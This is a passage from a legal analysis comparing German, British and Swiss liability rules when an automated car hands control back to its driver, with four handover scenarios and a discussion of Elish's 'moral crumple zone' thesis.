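| Missed closure, Germany | Probably not the driver*, but perhaps individual employees | The keeper's insurer | The manufacturer |
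| Missed closure, Britain | Not the user, and the company only if it hid or misstated safety information | The car's insurer | The responsible company |

An insurer pays first in all eight cases. The two countries differ mainly in whom they might punish and what a regulator can do to the company.

### Early takeover

When the driver takes the wheel, the barrier is 61 m away. Braking at 8 m/s² from 110 km/h takes 58 m, so the driver can stop in time only by braking fully at once. A driver who hesitates for half a second hits the barrier at about 51 km/h.

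A German prosecutor could charge the driver with negligently injuring the passenger. The driver responded promptly, as section 1b requires, so the case would depend on the last two seconds. German law has no special rule for dangers that the car created, but a driver is not negligent for failing to do the impossible. In Britain, section 47(3) expressly protects the driver unless their own driving fell below a reasonable standard in the circumstances. Courts in both countries would probably acquit, though it is unclear how much allowance a British court would make for someone who was reading six seconds before the crash.

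If nobody is hurt, the German driver risks only a fine, because careless damage to a barrier is not a crime. Pappelbaum (2026), in *Neue Verjährungsfrist für Bußgeldbescheide ab 1. Juli 2026*, reports that the authorities now have six months to pursue traffic offences of this kind, instead of three. The car's record of who was in control should still exist then, because the law requires it to be kept for three years after an accident.

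In Britain, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable for accidents that a car causes, even partly, "when driving itself". Although a human was driving at the moment of impact, the Act arguably still applies if the car had approached too fast or issued its takeover demand too late. The passenger can expect payment either way, since the same insurer normally covers the driver's negligence. Whether the Act applies matters more to a driver who is also hurt. The Act covers insured people, so the driver can claim under it if the car was partly to blame, with a reduction for their own share, but not if the driver alone caused the crash.

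The collision itself is not a traffic infraction under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, because the driver had already switched the feature off. Driving into the roadworks too fast could be an infraction, and the British regulator could then act against the company.

### No response

Under German law, a driver who falls asleep is probably at fault for continuing the trip while tired, and a prosecutor could charge them with negligently injuring the van driver. The van driver arguably should have kept enough distance to stop. If so, the law divides the loss between the two vehicles' keepers according to how much each vehicle contributed to it.

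British law also reduces the payment by the van driver's share. To work out that share, the 2018 Act treats the car's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault. Without this fiction, a court would have nothing to weigh against the van driver's carelessness when no other human had been careless.

The insurer might object that the car was no longer driving itself when the van arrived, since a system approved under Regulation 157 switches off at a standstill. The objection is weak because the car was driving itself when it stopped in the lane, and the stop helped cause the crash. If a court accepted the objection, the van driver would have to prove that the sleeping user was negligent, and the same insurer would normally still have to pay. The Act also treats causally related accidents as one, which should help a motorcyclist who then runs into the van.

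The British user loses their immunity when the ten seconds end, although it is unclear which offence they have committed. The company may also be held responsible. Someone who stops in a motorway lane for no good reason commits an offence, and the 2024 Act requires the regulator to assume that nothing can be proved about the state of mind of the imaginary human driver. On a strict reading, even a correct automatic stop might therefore count as an infraction. The Secretary of State could then issue a redress notice, which can cover "inconvenience or annoyance" as well as damage, so in theory the company might have to compensate everyone the stop delays. However, the power is discretionary, and it would be odd to penalise a company for a stop that its authorisation requires.

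In Germany, the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) would have little reason to act, because Regulation 157 allows the car to stop in its lane if it cannot safely reach the shoulder.

### Ignored smoke

The two laws differ most here. The German driver must take over without being asked once they recognise that the conditions for proper use no longer hold. This driver saw the smoke, so they could argue only that a smoking engine does not end proper use, and a court is unlikely to accept that. A driver who never looked up would have a better defence, unless they had smelled the smoke.

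The British user has no duty to take over before a demand, and commits no offence such as careless driving. The new offence of using an automated vehicle in a dangerous state does not apply either, because section 54, in *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, requires the danger to have been obvious when the user switched the feature on, and there was no smoke then.

An older offence might still apply. British law forbids using a vehicle whose condition involves a danger of injury, and the user-in-charge counts as the driver for everything except the way the car is driven. A prosecutor could argue that the user went on using a burning car. But the user can stop using it only by taking the wheel and pulling over, so a conviction would in effect require users to take over without a demand, which the Law Commissions had concluded they should not have to do. The prosecutor's argument still has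 some force, because Parliament kept the user responsible for the car's condition and this user knew about the danger.

The immunity also applies only to criminal law. The 2018 Act leaves other people's civil liability unchanged, so a civil court could still find that the user had been careless.

### Missed closure

The German driver has probably done nothing wrong, because someone reading a novel cannot see cones or signs. If courts expected drivers to look up from time to time, the driver could be guilty of negligently injuring the road worker.

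German criminal law applies to individuals, not companies. To hold somebody at the manufacturer responsible, a prosecutor would have to show that a particular engineer or manager could have foreseen and prevented the failure. That is difficult when hundreds of people have worked on the software. The KBA is better placed to act, since EU rules on approval and market surveillance allow it to require repairs or a recall.

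The British user is immune. A human who drove through a closed lane into a road worker would almost certainly have been careless, so the car has committed an infraction. The Secretary of State could suspend the authorisation on suspicion alone while investigating.

The company commits a crime only if it gave the regulator false safety information or withheld information it had to provide. It could commit this offence if, for example, its tests had shown that the system overlooked one lane closure in 500 and it left this out of a required report. An individual convicted of the offence faces up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if somebody dies or is seriously injured and the missing information would have revealed a greater risk of this kind of incident. The company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions. It cannot be both convicted and given a monetary penalty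 for the same conduct.

Somebody might also have removed the signs, making the closure hard to detect. In England and Wales, that person could face up to 14 years in prison under another new offence if the car kills or seriously injures someone as a result.

After paying the road worker, the British insurer can recover the money from the company only by showing negligence or a defective product, as German insurers already must. It may have an easier claim against the owner. If the car missed the closure because the owner had not installed an update they should have known was critical to safety, the policy may let the insurer recover the payment from the owner.

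### Why the answers differ

German law still treats the person in the seat as the driver but changes what a careful driver has to do. A court has to judge that person's conduct, including what they noticed and why they reacted when they did. British law removes the person's liability for the driving until the transition period ends, so a court first has to establish whether the period had ended, which the car's record can often show.

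German law is stricter in some handovers and British law in others. Someone who could have taken over after four seconds but keeps reading until the ninth has culpably delayed under German law but is still immune in Britain. Someone who needs 11 seconds to put a laptop away and check the mirrors may have a good excuse in Germany but has lost the immunity in Britain, although a prosecutor would still have to prove an offence.

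The British rule is easier to know in advance, which helps a driver decide whether to open a book. The German rule fits individual cases better, but drivers learn only afterwards whether they were quick enough. Another advantage of the British approach is that it makes a company answerable for the driving itself, so the regulator can respond to a single traffic infraction without first finding a defect. In Germany, the manufacturer answers for its product.

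### Switzerland: nothing in the hands

Under Swiss rules, reading the novel would itself be a problem. *Automatisiertes Fahren* (Lüthi, 2025), a legal guide from the Swiss accident-prevention centre BFU, explains that drivers may let go of the wheel only on motorways with separated directions, and only after checking that the system has taken over. They do not have to watch the road constantly but may not do anything that could delay a takeover. Lüthi concludes that this bans everything that involves holding something, such as texting, reading a newspaper, working on a laptop or eating with both hands.

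The official documents conflict on phone use. The government's message on the revised traffic act gave using a smartphone as an example of what a driver might do, but the notes on the later ordinance rule out picking up objects. Lüthi expects the courts to settle which activities are allowed.

Research gives the restriction some support. Zhang and colleagues found that holding a device delays a takeover much more than doing a visual task without holding one. The Swiss rule targets that larger delay and may allow drivers to watch a film on the dashboard. But Lüthi also thinks that drivers must keep an eye on the traffic, which would leave them little time to watch a film.

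Like German drivers, Swiss drivers must react to obvious circumstances. According to the official notes, these must be noticeable even to someone who has looked away from the road, for example abrupt braking or steering, or sudden heavy rain or snow. A driver who saw smoke and ignored it would probably be at fault in Switzerland too.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

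One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft.

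Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take control, even though people are bad at taking over in an emergency they have not been following. If the handover then fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the failure can only be counted as the pilot's.

She sees the same pattern in a 2018 crash in Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

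Elish writes about public blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability, though she thinks blame can influence liability. She also accepts that some systems have no moral crumple zone. For example, when software errors in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians.

### Testing the argument on the four handovers

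Defenders of the present laws can reply that the laws were designed to prevent this and that they move the blame to companies. Immunity protects the user from prosecution, strict liability allows victims to be compensated without blaming the driver, and Regulation 157 requires the car to stop if nobody takes over.

The missed closure supports the reply best. The person who was reading had almost no control, and neither country is likely to punish them. In Britain the company must answer to a regulator even if nobody can identify the engineer who made the mistake.

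Elish's argument fits the early takeover much better. The system set the speed and the timing of the demand, and the driver had control for two seconds. Yet the record would show a demand, a prompt takeover and a crash with the system off, which makes the driver look responsible. Section 47(3) largely deals with this problem in British criminal law. In a German civil claim, the driver still has to disprove fault, although insurance will normally cover the cost.

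The driver who never responded had more control, because an awake driver could have taken over. Regulation 157 also avoids the weakness that Elish found in autopilot certification, because it requires the car to keep driving and then stop itself, as well as give the driver ten seconds. But the driver did not choose where the car stopped, and in Britain the stopping place may decide whether they have committed an offence. Blaming the driver would be hardest to justify if they had suffered a stroke, for which the 2024 Act provides no special defence.

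The case of the ignored smoke shows a drawback of protecting users too broadly. This driver knew about the danger and could have acted, so blaming them is fair. Germany can punish them, but Britain may be unable to. The German rule is more worrying when the driver noticed nothing, because the smoke will probably seem obvious to everyone once the car has burned.

The reply also overstates the benefits of strict liability. In Germany it falls on the keeper, not the manufacturer. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that these costs are expected to shift increasingly to manufacturers, but where insurers cannot recover the money, owners still pay through their premiums. Britain's rule on missed updates can even make the owner pay the whole bill. That may be fair if the owner ignored repeated warnings, but much less so if the notice was easy to miss.

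The law has less influence over public blame. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a widely reported accident. The Therac-25 accidents, by contrast, became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. Britain's 2024 Act requires the government to have arrangements for investigating the causes of incidents and to publish yearly reports on how automated vehicles perform, but newspapers will cover an accident before the investigation or the yearly report is finished.

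Elish also warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. A British driver who took over early and broke a leg at the barrier might assume the crash was their fault, and never ask for the car's record or claim from the insurer.
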